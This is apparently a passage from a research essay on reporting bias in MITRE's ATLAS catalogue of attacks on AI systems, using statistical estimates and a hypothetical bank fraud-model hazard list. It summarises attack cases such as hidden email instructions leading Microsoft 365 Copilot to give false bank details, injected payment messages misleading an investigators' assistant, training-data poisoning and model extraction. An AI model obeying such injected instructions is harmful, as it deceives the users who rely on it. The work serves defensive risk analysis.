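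No hospital is a target in the ATLAS incidents, although hospitals do suffer conventional cyberattacks. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) tested how well public sources covered known attacks. Its sample had 14 attacks on healthcare, second only to energy with 15, and reports from leading security vendors covered 79% of the healthcare attacks. So neither a lack of interest among attackers nor a general lack of reporting on hospitals can explain why ATLAS has no hospital targets.

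However, an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers is much easier to notice than a manipulated model. The remaining explanations are that few hospitals rely on models an attacker could usefully manipulate, or that hospitals do rely on such models and nobody has noticed an attack. Counting the models in clinical use would test the first explanation. To test the second, auditors would have to compare a model's rankings with what later happened to the patients.

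**Industrial operators** also suffer many conventional attacks. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) drew on a collection of 16,729 publicly known cyber events from January 2014 to March 2026. In sectors close to industrial control systems, a larger share of attacks disrupted operations, had physical effects or corrupted data. Corrupted data could mislead a model that predicts machine failures, but the case would probably be recorded as an attack on the plant rather than on the model.

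The missing information is often about the attack method. Operators of essential services in the United Kingdom must by law report serious incidents, but *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) found that much of the data collected from the authorities did not show how attackers first got in. Records with that gap are unlikely to reveal whether a model was involved. A lack of attacks is therefore not the general explanation for the missing industrial cases, but it remains unclear whether the cause is little AI use or poor recording. Investigators could help distinguish between the two by noting, for each incident, whether any affected equipment sent data to a model.

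**Defence and intelligence bodies** have the clearest reason to disclose little, because secrecy rules can stop them from giving the permission MITRE requires. Secrecy also hides from outsiders whether these bodies use many vulnerable models and how often anyone attacks them. Public reports do cover conventional attacks on armed forces. Those attacks often leave traces outside the victim's network, such as the phishing pages that SecureWorks studied. But manipulating a model on a classified network would leave no traces for outsiders to find. Published audits and contract announcements could at least show which kinds of AI system these bodies use.

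**Users outside English-speaking countries** are the group with the most evidence of a reporting problem. In AIAAIC the United Kingdom has almost three times as many entries as India, which has roughly twenty times as many people. Population is a poor measure of AI use, so this comparison alone doesn't prove under-reporting. The findings on Africa and Latin America are stronger, because independent centres found conventional attacks in countries where commercial reports had located none, so at least part of that gap was clearly due to reporting.

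Local government employees in the Chinese city of Wenzhou wore printed masks of their colleagues' faces to fool a face recognition attendance system and clock in for people who were absent. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes the case in a summary marked as AI-generated. ATLAS does not include the case, although it was a real evasion attack on an AI system in daily use and had become public. Either the case never reached MITRE, or MITRE chose not to add it.

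### Missing attackers

**States** appear in ATLAS mainly as users of AI. APT28's malware, for example, used a language model to write its commands. No incident involves a known state-backed attacker deceiving or corrupting a model. Lack of disclosure explains this absence less convincingly than it does for most groups, because security companies like to write about states and would have had good reason to publicise an attack on a customer's model if they had recognised it. In the study of critical infrastructure, leading vendors' reports covered 94% of 17 attacks by states and 74% of 34 by criminals, though with samples this small the difference could be chance.

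Attacks that went unseen or unrecognised are also missing from the record. A state might target a military system, or an activist who has no security company. It might also work through private contractors, which makes the attacker harder to identify. Citizen Lab says China increasingly does this.

The record is also skewed towards certain attacking states. When commercial reports attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. When independent centres named a state, it was usually a different one, such as Mexico, Ethiopia or Saudi Arabia. In ATLAS, the one state-backed group is Russian and the three companies accused of copying Claude are Chinese. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a complete list of the countries that analysts should worry about.

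**Insiders** do not need to break in, because they may already be able to edit training data or know which mistakes a system tolerates. They have this opportunity wherever organisations use AI, so neither low AI use nor a lack of opportunity explains their absence from the record very well. Employers can also deal with an attack privately by dismissing the employee. The Wenzhou employees came to light because surveillance cameras had filmed them, but cameras would not expose a clerk who mislabelled training records. We cannot estimate how common insider attacks are from one case, and disciplinary files and access logs would be better evidence. Nobody has identified the attacker in half of the ATLAS incidents, so some of those attackers may also have been insiders.

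**Competitors** are the attackers in one incident, the alleged copying of Claude. Anthropic could examine its own traffic and chose to make a public accusation. A small company might never notice such copying, or might prefer to settle privately. Fewer companies have a model worth copying than use one, so the low count may partly reflect how rarely such copying happens. Providers that kept their old query logs could distinguish between these explanations by searching the logs for the patterns Anthropic described.

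**Ordinary fraudsters** are almost certainly far more numerous than the record suggests. ATLAS includes ProKYC, the tool for beating identity checks, and two frauds that ended in court. Nobody would keep selling a tool like ProKYC for long without customers, yet no customer has a case study. Some knowledge of fraud may also go into MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework, which describes fraudsters' tactics and techniques in general. Cunningham (2026) lists that framework beside the ATLAS work.

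### How court cases make fraudsters visible

Prosecutors make their case in public, so a fraud can become known even if the organisation that lost money wants no publicity. The Shanghai fraud came to light through a prosecution. In January 2021 local prosecutors posted a notice about the two suspects on the messaging service WeChat, and a newspaper then reported how the scheme worked. One suspect explained how the pair had used a special phone to hijack the camera. Without such a confession, MITRE might not have been able to break the attack into eight steps.

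Reported details can change as a case proceeds. FindBiometrics reported on a man who allegedly used fake driving licences and a red wig to file at least 78 claims in California, worth about $900,000. This appears to be an early account of the ID.me case, which MITRE records as involving at least 180 claims and $3.4 million. A catalogue entry based on the first charges would have understated the fraud by more than half.

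Court cases also over-represent persistent offenders. If each false claim carries an independent 0.5% chance of leading to an arrest, somebody who files 180 claims has a chance of 1 − 0.995¹⁸⁰, or about 59%, of being caught. If 1,000 people file one claim each and 10 people file 180 each, about five of the first group and six of the second would end up in court. More than half of the defendants would then be prolific fraudsters, although such people make up only 1% of all the fraudsters.

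Court records give a less distorted picture to an analyst who is studying claims, because the 10 prolific fraudsters in this example file 1,800 of the 2,800 claims. But the records would still contain little about people who tried once, failed and gave up, or who operated from a country that would not extradite them.

Payment data can reveal fraud without an arrest. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) used 35 million transactions to group cards by how suspicious their use looked. It then compared US states that introduced identity verification at different times in 2020 and 2021. Verification cut payouts to suspicious cards by 27% and had little effect on the others.

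This method covers people who have never appeared in court, but a suspicious card does not prove fraud or show how anyone got past the checks. The payments that continued might have gone to people with forged licences, people with deepfake videos or honest claimants with unusual spending habits. Bank data could therefore help to estimate how much fraud the record misses, but an ATLAS case study would still need somebody to explain how the fraud was done.

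## What may be concluded from an entry, and from the absence of one?

An entry in a threat catalogue can support the claim that an attack is possible, but not, by itself, that it is frequent. Analysts need to know how frequent an attack is to assess its likelihood, so they may be tempted to infer frequency from the number of case studies, a maturity label, or the absence of any record.

### Possibility and frequency

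One successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but only on the system that was attacked. Zenity's exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot proved that, in August 2024, hidden instructions in an email could make that assistant give an employee false bank details. An analyst can reasonably conclude that any assistant that reads a user's mail should be tested in a similar way. The exercise does not prove that the attack works on another company's assistant or on later versions of Copilot.

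Attacks often work less well outside test conditions. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite an evaluation in which attackers always succeeded when they had full knowledge of a model, but at most a third of the time when they had the imperfect knowledge a real attacker would have. A company's successful attack on its own product may therefore be a poor guide to an outsider's chances.

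To estimate how often attacks happen, an analyst needs a count of attacks and a denominator, such as the number of systems in use. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists denominators among the data needed to turn counts of AI incidents into rates. ATLAS provides no denominators, and its exercises do not add to the count of real attacks, because researchers chose to run them. Twenty exercises that use prompt injection are good evidence that it works on many products, but they do not show how often criminals use it.

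An incident also shows that somebody outside a test had both a reason to attack and the means. It sets a minimum for how often the attack happened, though no record can establish a maximum. The ID.me record, for example, establishes that at least 180 fraudulent claims took place.

### What the maturity labels measure

In the July 2026 data file, MITRE gives a maturity label to each of 178 techniques and sub-techniques:

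| Label | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 | 10% |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 | 52% |
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 | 38% |
| All | 101 | 77 | 178 | 100% |

The file has 68 Realized entries for 18 incidents because each incident involves several techniques, many of them ordinary. For 22 of the 68, MITRE gives "Enterprise" as the only platform and names no type of AI. These 22 include phishing, the use of stolen accounts and the purchase of consumer hardware. The Realized label is correct for them, but it shows only that people who attack AI systems also use other attackers' techniques.

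Broad entries reach the Realized label more easily than specific ones, because an incident involving any form of the technique can count. LLM Prompt Injection is labelled Realized, and so is its direct form, in which the attacker types the instruction. The indirect form, in which the attacker hides the instruction in something the model reads, is only Demonstrated. An analyst assessing an email assistant needs the label for the indirect form but could easily use the Realized label by mistake.

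Some labels are hard to reconcile with the descriptions beside them. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing only Feasible, although its description of the technique mentions businesses that suffered significant losses from it. This may be because MITRE's definition of Realized requires an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system, and deepfake phishing targets people. But MITRE labels Generate Malicious Commands Realized based on APT28's malware, which used a language model to attack ordinary computers.

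The entries on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a language model, are similarly puzzling. Extract LLM System Prompt is labelled Feasible, while a separate entry for discovering the system prompt is labelled Demonstrated, even though the two describe nearly the same act. The labels probably depend on which entry the person writing a case study happened to choose.

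MITRE can give the Realized label only for incidents it knows about. If criminals poison a bank's fraud model and the bank tells nobody, the techniques they used keep their existing labels. A Demonstrated label can therefore mean either that no criminal has used the technique or that criminals have used it and no report has reached MITRE. A technique's label can also be too high if MITRE counts steps that an attacker "could have" taken, like those in the Clearview AI record.

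The age of an entry also matters. MITRE created six of the 18 Feasible entries in 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to demonstrate them or report an incident. Nine others date from May 2021, including model inversion and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model.

For these older entries, the lack of a demonstration is better evidence than the lack of an incident, because researchers usually want to publish and can try both attacks on public models. If no demonstration on a realistic system has entered ATLAS in five years, the attacks may be difficult in practice, or researchers may have published demonstrations that nobody sent to MITRE.

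### Ranking risks with the filter

Cunningham and Dotter recommend the maturity filter for prioritising threats. This is reasonable if users take "mature" to describe the evidence, but not if they treat the labels as a ranking of risk.

The invented recording probabilities from the earlier example of a chatbot and a bank illustrate the problem. Call the recording probability q. For a conspicuous attack on a public chatbot, q was 0.146, and for the quiet poisoning of a fraud model it was 0.000675. If n independent attacks take place, the chance that at least one enters the catalogue, and so earns the technique its Realized label, is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

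- 10 conspicuous attacks earn the label with a probability of 79%.
- 1,000 quiet attacks earn it with a probability of 49%.

The quiet technique is 100 times as common here, but it is less likely to be labelled Realized. An analyst who filters for Realized techniques would have about an even chance of excluding it.

The filter also doesn't account for how much harm a technique could do. It would keep Consumer Hardware, which is Realized, and remove Poison AI Model, which is Demonstrated, even though poisoning could do more harm to the hospital model that ranks patients by urgency. A Realized label is a good reason not to dismiss a technique as theoretical, but it doesn't follow that techniques with lower labels can be dismissed.

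### What silence is worth

Suppose an analyst searches ATLAS for a kind of attack and finds nothing. How far this should lower their estimate of the number of such attacks depends on q, the probability that an attack is catalogued. If there were n independent attacks, the probability that none was catalogued is (1 − q)ⁿ.

For 1,000 quiet attacks, the probability that the catalogue has no entry for any of them is (1 − 0.000675)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.51. If a thousand banks had their fraud models poisoned, the catalogue would still include none of the cases about half the time. For 1,000 conspicuous attacks, the probability is (1 − 0.146)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁶⁸.

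An analyst can use these figures to update a belief about how many attacks occurred. Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities, 1,000 attacks or none, and at first thinks them equally likely. Finding no record is certain if there were no attacks and has a probability of 0.51 if there were 1,000 quiet ones. After finding no record, the analyst should therefore lower the probability of 1,000 attacks from 50% to 0.51 / (0.51 + 1), or 34%, which is only a modest change.

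The result also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand:

| Probability of 1,000 attacks before the search | After finding no record, quiet attacks | After finding no record, conspicuous attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Practically 0 |
| 50% | 34% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 82% | Practically 0 |

For conspicuous attacks, the catalogue determines the analyst's final estimate, whatever the initial one was, but the absence of an entry for a quiet attack lowers the initial estimate only slightly.

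It would take 19 conspicuous attacks, or about 4,440 quiet ones, to make the absence of any entry surprising, meaning less than 5% likely.

In practice nobody knows q. An analyst who starts from even odds that the 1,000 attacks happened, and gives equal weight to both values of q, would end with a probability of 20%. The absence of an entry would also change the analyst's view of q, because if the attacks did happen, they were almost certainly of a kind that rarely gets reported.

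The formula assumes that each attack has an independent chance of entering the catalogue. Real attacks come in campaigns, and MITRE tends to give a campaign one record. If the 1,000 quiet attacks were 10 campaigns, each with a single chance of 0.000675, the probability of finding no entry would rise to 0.99, and the search would be almost worthless. That is probably too pessimistic, since a long campaign gives its victims many chances to notice something. Still, assuming independence overstates what can be concluded from the absence of an entry.

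### From few incidents to modest spending

Raff and colleagues make the most developed argument that companies should not spend heavily on protecting their models. They reviewed the literature and a set of reported cases, most of them from ATLAS, and concluded that most companies do not need robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot easily manipulate.

Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they don't use weak signals that help with prediction but that an attacker could exploit.

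The core of their argument is a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the fraction of its predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, the comparison is simple:

- The ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which equals 1 − A + Ap.
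- The robust model's error rate is 1 − A + z.
- The two are equal when z = Ap.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. If attacks are rarer, the required accuracy is higher, and the extra cost of training makes robustness even less attractive.

The result depends heavily on p, which Raff and colleagues do not measure. They assign it values such as "low" and "medium" based on the scenario and their own judgment. For poisoning, they set p at about zero, however much the attacker knows about the model. They had looked for poisoning cases in which the attacker lacked full knowledge, found none, and suggested that such attacks are too difficult.

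Their rules for choosing cases contributed to that result by excluding attacks that relied on human effort alone, including Tay, and cases with no other detailed reference. The VirusTotal case, the only other ATLAS incident with known corruption of training data, would also be excluded because its record currently cites no references.

Even without this problem, the absence of cases would be weak evidence. The public is unlikely to see the poisoning of a private model, and with the lower value of q, a lack of cases moves an analyst only from even odds to about a one in three chance, which does not justify setting p to zero. The inference is much stronger for attacks that the public can see, where a low count probably does mean few attacks.

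Whether the unseen attacks matter depends on what they cost. Suppose a bank's fraud model checks 10 million transactions a year with 95% accuracy, and a robust version would be 0.1 percentage points less accurate. Ignoring the cost of training, the same break-even calculation gives these thresholds:

| Cost of an error caused by an attacker | Attacks a year at which robustness breaks even |
|---|---|
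| The same as an ordinary error | About 10,500 |
| 100 times an ordinary error | About 105 |

If fraudsters disguise 1,000 transactions a year and nobody reports it, the bank is still right to keep its ordinary model in the first case but wrong to do so in the second, and it would find no warning in the catalogue. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower who defaults may repay voluntarily or after legal action, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate.

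### The reply from motive and cheaper alternatives

Those who argue for modest spending can answer that their low estimates do not rest on counts alone. Raff and colleagues also ask what an attacker would gain and whether there is an easier way to get it.

Somebody who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could subtly alter a scan so that a model misreads it, but altering the medical record would take much less effort. Malware writers can hide their code from modern antivirus systems with widely available "packing" tools and do not need machine learning. An attacker who would have to modify a large amount of training data would probably do better with another method.

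This is a sound reply, because the filters that keep attacks out of the record do not affect evidence about motive. In the calculation above, that evidence changes the analyst's starting probability. Someone persuaded by these arguments might begin at 10% instead of 50% and end at 5% after finding no cases. Most of the confidence in that 5% comes from the reasoning about motive rather than the catalogue, so an analyst who relies on this argument should write that reasoning down and invite others to challenge it.

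A judgment that an attack is unrealistic can be wrong. Raff and colleagues considered it unrealistic to steal models through queries, because a competitor could more easily build its own model and a copy would always lag behind the original. Anthropic has since accused competitors of copying Claude, and MITRE now labels Extract AI Model as Realized. If the accusation is right, some well-funded competitors did find copying worthwhile.

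The easiest method also depends on the attacker. Poisoning may be easy for a clerk who already labels the training data but roundabout for a stranger.

Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing training data, so that later tampering can be detected, and restricting who can query a model. They also think robust models are justified in some cases, such as when attackers can get their own copy of a product and study it, as they can with antivirus software.

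They also suggest that a company pick predictions at random and have people check them carefully, which would put a probable ceiling on p, the rate of attack. If p were 0.1%, a check of 3,000 predictions would find no attacks only about 5% of the time, so a company that finds none can be fairly confident that p is below 0.1%. Because the company chooses the sample, each case has a known chance of being examined, which is not true of ATLAS.

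Audits also have limits. In the bank example, an audit would need about 2,850 clean checks to show that attacks are below the break-even rate if all errors cost the same, and about 284,000 if an attack costs 100 times as much. Both figures assume that the people checking can recognise an attack.

### Bounds for unreported cases

An analyst may want to know a proportion, such as the share of attacks that target the model itself. A method developed by the economist Charles Manski calculates the lowest and highest values the proportion could take if unreported cases were included, without assuming anything about what those cases were like.

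Let s be the share of reported cases that are of a given kind, and ρ the fraction of all cases that went unreported. The true share is at least (1 − ρ)s, if none of the unreported cases are of that kind, and at most (1 − ρ)s + ρ, if all of them are. These bounds differ by ρ.

Six of the 18 ATLAS incidents, or 33%, involved an attack on a model or its safeguards. The bounds on the true share are:

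| Fraction unreported | Total incidents implied | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 20 | 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 36 | 17% | 67% |
| 90% | 180 | 3% | 93% |
| 99% | 1,800 | 0.3% | 99.3% |

If nine in ten incidents go unreported, the record is compatible with almost any answer. Collecting more reports of the same kind would help only if it reduced the unreported fraction.

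Srivastava and Sah ask whether harm from AI incidents in general becomes more likely as systems become more automated. They note that the AI Incident Database favours highly visible events, and propose using Manski's bounds to find out how much of an apparent effect this could explain. The interval between the bounds widens as the unreported fraction grows.

Comparisons are especially fragile because both sides are uncertain. As an invented example, suppose researchers follow 100 highly automated systems and 100 that people supervise closely, but can find out what happened to only 80 in each group. They find harm in 24 of the 80 automated systems (30%) and 8 of the 80 supervised ones (10%). If the 20 missing systems in each group could have gone either way, the true rate is between 24% and 44% for the automated systems and between 8% and 28% for the supervised ones. The automated systems'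 rate could therefore be anywhere from 36 percentage points higher to 4 points lower. With only a fifth of the outcomes missing, the researchers could not be sure that automation increased harm.

An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption. Attacks on models are often harder to notice than stolen passwords, so one might assume that they make up at least as large a share of unreported incidents as of reported ones. With 90% of incidents unreported, the range for ATLAS would then shrink from 3–93% to 33–93%. An analyst who thinks companies are more likely to hide ordinary break-ins would reject this assumption, and the lower bound would return to 3%.

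The method needs a value for ρ, and nobody has one for attacks on AI systems. It also applies only to shares. The record gives a minimum for the number of attacks, but there is no upper bound without outside evidence about how many go unreported.

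## How complete can a hazard list drawn from the case studies be?

An analyst who has read every case study in ATLAS still needs to know how much the record leaves out. Two statistical methods use the pattern of what a survey found to estimate what it missed. British codebreakers devised one during the Second World War, and biologists use the other to count wild animals. An analyst can apply both to threat catalogues, but each relies on assumptions that the catalogues don't meet.

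### How often the next technique would be new

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the first method while breaking German ciphers. If f₁ of n observations are of types that appear only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is f₁/n. Suppose we pick one of the n observations at random and treat it as the last to arrive. It would have been new only if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of f₁ of the n observations.

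*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to software to find faults. Software may still be unsafe after a week of fuzzing without a discovery, but the method estimates how likely the next input is to reveal something new. When Böhme fuzzed six programs for a combined 8.2 months, the estimates had fairly little bias and became more precise as the number of inputs grew.

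The calculation also works on case studies if each use of a technique counts as one observation. These are the eight records that MITRE numbers CS0009 to CS0016:

| Case study | Type | Techniques used | Techniques found in none of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Incident | 4 | 3 |
| Internal Microsoft Azure service | Exercise | 8 | 1 |
| New Microsoft AI product | Exercise | 5 | 2 |
| Commercial face identification service | Exercise | 10 | 2 |
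| Android apps | Exercise | 10 | 6 |
| Kaspersky malware detector | Exercise | 9 | 2 |
| PyTorch | Incident | 3 | 2 |
| MathGPT | Exercise | 9 | 6 |
| All | | 58 | 24 |

The eight records contain 58 uses of 37 distinct techniques, and 24 of those techniques appear only once. If MITRE added another record of the same sort, an estimated 24/58, or about 41%, of its techniques would be missing from these eight.

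That figure describes uses of techniques. To estimate how many techniques exist, ecologists' formulas also use the number of types that appear exactly twice, which is eight here. A common formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of types seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice. This gives 37 + 24²/(2 × 8) = 73, so the eight records would contain about half of all techniques. The formula gives a minimum, which here is well below the 178 techniques and sub-techniques listed in MITRE's July 2026 file.

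Both estimates are rough because the sample is tiny compared with those in fuzzing, where Google's service alone was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote. Techniques also appear in groups, since a team attacking a model needs several that work together, so the sample is closer to eight independent observations than to 58.

The share of a record's techniques that appear nowhere else in the sample varies widely. It was one of eight in the Azure exercise and three of four in the Tay case. An analyst with only the first seven records would have predicted that 19/49, or 39%, of the techniques in the MathGPT case would be new. The actual share was 67%, largely because MathGPT was the only one of the eight attacks to use prompt injection.

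The estimate also depends on how finely MITRE divides techniques. If each sub-technique counts as part of its parent, the sample contains 30 techniques, 16 of which appear once, and the estimate drops to 28%.

A larger sample would reduce these problems but would not reveal attacks that nobody reports. Böhme's estimates cover only faults that the testing tool can recognise, in the part of the program it can reach. Similarly, estimates from ATLAS cover only attacks that can get through the reporting process. Suppose researchers published 1,000 more chatbot exercises that between them repeated every technique in the sample. No technique would appear only once, so the estimate would fall to 0%, but a bank's poisoned fraud model would be no more likely to be reported.

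### Comparing two catalogues

Biologists can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake. If the lake holds N fish, the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, then m/n₂ is roughly n₁/N, so N is about n₁ × n₂ / m.

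Two catalogues can take the place of the two catches. Suppose 100 types of attack exist. Catalogue A lists 40 of them, catalogue B lists 30, and 12 are in both. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, which is correct. Together the catalogues contain 58 types, so 42 are missing from both.

The method assumes that an attack's presence in one catalogue does not affect its chance of being in the other. If B's editors copy entries from A, the overlap grows and the estimate falls:

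| What B's editors copy from A | Types in A | Types in B | Types in both | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 42 |
| 10 types that B lacked | 40 | 40 | 22 | 73 | 15 |
| All 28 types that B lacked | 40 | 58 | 40 | 58 | 0 |

The copied entries give no information about attacks outside A, but they make the two catalogues look nearly complete. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such entries "precaptured" in *Recapture or Precapture?* and compare copying them to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second.

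Entries may pass between AI catalogues in this way. Like the Tay record, MITRE's records of LLM Jacking, ProKYC and ChatGPT's invented software package names cite the AI Incident Database. These citations do not prove copying, because an editor may have found a case independently and added the link later, but an analyst cannot assume that the lists are independent.

Statistical models can allow for some dependence between lists, but the total can remain uncertain. Jones and colleagues examined three official lists of people in England with serious drug problems: those in treatment, those arrested for possession and those on probation. The lists overlapped partly because the criminal justice system refers people to treatment. Together they contained 192,551 people. Four models that fitted the data perfectly gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000, and choosing between them required knowing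 how people moved from one list to another. An analyst comparing threat catalogues would similarly need to know where each entry came from.

Lists can also overlap too much without any copying. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by communication between lists from dependence that can arise from the nature of the events. Suppose two catalogues are compiled independently, and each has a 50% chance of including any of 100 conspicuous attacks and a 1% chance of including any of 100 quiet ones. On average, each catalogue contains 51 attacks, and about 25 are in both. The estimate is 51 × 51 / 25, or about 104. The true total is 200, so the estimate leaves out nearly all the quiet attacks.

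The estimate could also be too high if one catalogue relied on security companies and the other on journalists, because they might cover different events and so overlap very little.

Published totals don't always include the overlap that the formula needs. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues collected 93 distinct threats and reported several that they considered missing from ATLAS. They attributed 26 to ATLAS, 12 to the AI Incident Database and 55 to research papers. These figures add up to 93, so each threat appears to be counted under only one source, and an analyst can't tell how many were in two. Foundjem and colleagues also describe the 26 from ATLAS as real-world incidents. ATLAS still had only 18 incidents in July 2026, so some of the 26 were probably exercises.

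### Two workshops on the same clinic

Researchers have tried capture-recapture on actual hazard lists in healthcare. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists look after patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, looked for risks on the same day.

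One group used structured brainstorming, with a facilitator asking "what if" questions about each step of the work, and found 61 risks in two hours. The other group worked through the ways each step could fail, rated them for likelihood and severity, and found 72 risks in six hours. Only 17 of the 61 risks on the first list had a full match on the second, and 11 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the second group rated most serious had a full match on the first list.

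Counting each partial match as half, Potts and colleagues estimated that about 190 risks existed. The two lists together contained about 110, so about 80 were missing from both. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. The same formula gives about 258 if partial matches don't count and about 150 if they count in full. Threat catalogues have the same problem, because two editors can describe one attack under different names.

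Both groups also worked from the same diagram of the service, which stopped at the service's boundary. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety. We can therefore learn little from the estimate of 190 about risks that both groups overlooked for the same reason.

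Potts and colleagues concluded that a service should combine several methods and data sources. They also recommended that teams record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change.

### The case for exercises

Because ATLAS includes exercises, it may support a more complete hazard list than a catalogue limited to known incidents. An analyst identifying hazards needs to know what could happen, and exercises can show that.

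The eight records support this argument. The two incidents contain seven techniques, and the six exercises contain 32. An analyst who ignored the exercises would miss 30 of the 37 distinct techniques. Keeping only the techniques marked Realized in the full catalogue would also remove hidden instructions in emails and direct changes to a model's weights.

However, researchers can only demonstrate attacks on systems they can reach:

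| Kind of system | Who can test it | Example in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Almost anybody with an internet connection | Google Translate |
| Product that people can install | Anybody who obtains a copy | Android apps |
| Internal system | The owner's staff and people they invite | Microsoft's internal Azure service |

Models are much easier to test when researchers can obtain them. In the Android exercise, researchers downloaded apps from Google's store, extracted the models and worked out how to insert a hidden trigger, without needing access to any company's network. They found 54 vulnerable apps, including some for recognising banknotes and for financial services.

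Microsoft's exercise on the Azure service shows that a red team can also test an internal system. The team entered the network through a valid account, found the model and its training data, and copied both. It then prepared misleading inputs offline and used them successfully against the live service. The exercise shows analysts that an ordinary intrusion can be the first stage of an attack on a model. But the record gives almost no detail about the weaknesses involved, which limits its use in choosing safeguards.

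A bank's transaction-fraud model is even harder for outsiders to test. Researchers cannot download it, and testing it on live payments without the bank's agreement could be a crime. None of the 42 case studies numbered CS0003 to CS0044 describes an attack on one.

Exercises can also miss techniques that incidents reveal. Five techniques in the sample, including Poison Training Data, appear only in the two incidents. Exercises elsewhere in the file cover poisoning, but often with public material. For example, researchers from Google and other organisations found that anyone could buy enough expired web domains to poison 10 popular datasets. A bank's payment history is not on the open web, so an attacker would have to corrupt it in another way.

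The defence therefore works well for chatbots and for products that researchers can install. For internal systems, the number of exercises is a poor guide to how complete the hazard list is.

### A hazard list for a bank's fraud model

A hypothetical bank uses a model to give every payment a fraud score and holds high-scoring payments until an investigator has examined them. Customers see only whether a payment goes through. Every month the bank retrains the model on investigators' decisions and customers' reports of fraud. Investigators also use an AI assistant that summarises each held payment, including any message from the payer.

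An analyst who works through ATLAS might derive these six hazards:

| Hazard | Catalogue entry | How it could arise at this bank | Effect of reporting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives fraudulent payments low scores. | Evade AI Model | Fraudsters make small test payments and imitate those that pass. | Thin evidence: most examples concern malware, phishing or faces. |
| The training data present fraud as legitimate. | Poison Training Data | A dishonest investigator clears fraudulent payments. | Very thin evidence: victims rarely notice or disclose this. |
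| The bank is running a model that it did not approve. | Poison AI Model | An intruder replaces the model file. | Thin evidence: most examples concern public or downloadable models. |
| An outsider has a copy of the model. | Extract AI Model, or ordinary theft of files | An intruder copies it and rehearses frauds offline. | Thin evidence: investigators may not record that an intruder took a model. |
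| The model gives legitimate payments high scores. | Erode AI Model Integrity | Fraudsters imitate a shop's customers until the retrained model distrusts them all. | Thin evidence: the bank may blame an ordinary error. |
| The assistant misleads investigators about a held payment. | LLM Prompt Injection | The payer hides an instruction in the payment message. | Ample evidence: researchers can easily test similar assistants. |

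Corrupted training data is probably a more serious hazard at this bank than the misleading assistant, although more case studies relate to the assistant. If the bank holds 1% of payments, an attack on the assistant can affect only that 1%, and an investigator can still check the original details. Corrupted training data can affect the score of every payment until somebody notices. The order would change if investigators routinely released payments based on the summary alone. If the bank had no such assistant, the hazard would not belong on the list, however many case studies described it.

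Some hazards are missing from the table because little or nothing in ATLAS suggests them. A dishonest employee with access to the scores might use them to infer private facts about customers. This is attribute inference, one of the classes that Kiribuchi and colleagues could not find in ATLAS in 2025. Investigators might also fall behind, so that the bank retrains the model before they have labelled the latest frauds. The model would then learn to treat those payments as legitimate, although nobody had attacked it. A safety analyst has to include accidents like this, which a catalogue of attacks is not designed to cover.

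Other hazards begin outside the model, as they did at the warfarin clinic. ATLAS has several cases about defeating identity checks. These are relevant to the fraud model even though it does not examine faces, because criminals can open accounts with fake identities and use those accounts to receive stolen money or build up a harmless-looking payment history. The analyst should record this connection even if another team is responsible for identity checks.

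Completeness also depends on how broadly the analyst defines each hazard. An analyst who starts from the model's outputs might list four failures: a fraudulent payment scores too low, a legitimate payment scores too high, a score arrives too late, or somebody learns something confidential. A list this broad may well be nearly complete, and the analyst can write it without consulting ATLAS, but it is less useful for choosing safeguards. A dishonest investigator and a fraudster who sends test payments can both cause low scores, but a second reviewer would help against the investigator, while limits on repeated small payments would hinder the fraudster.

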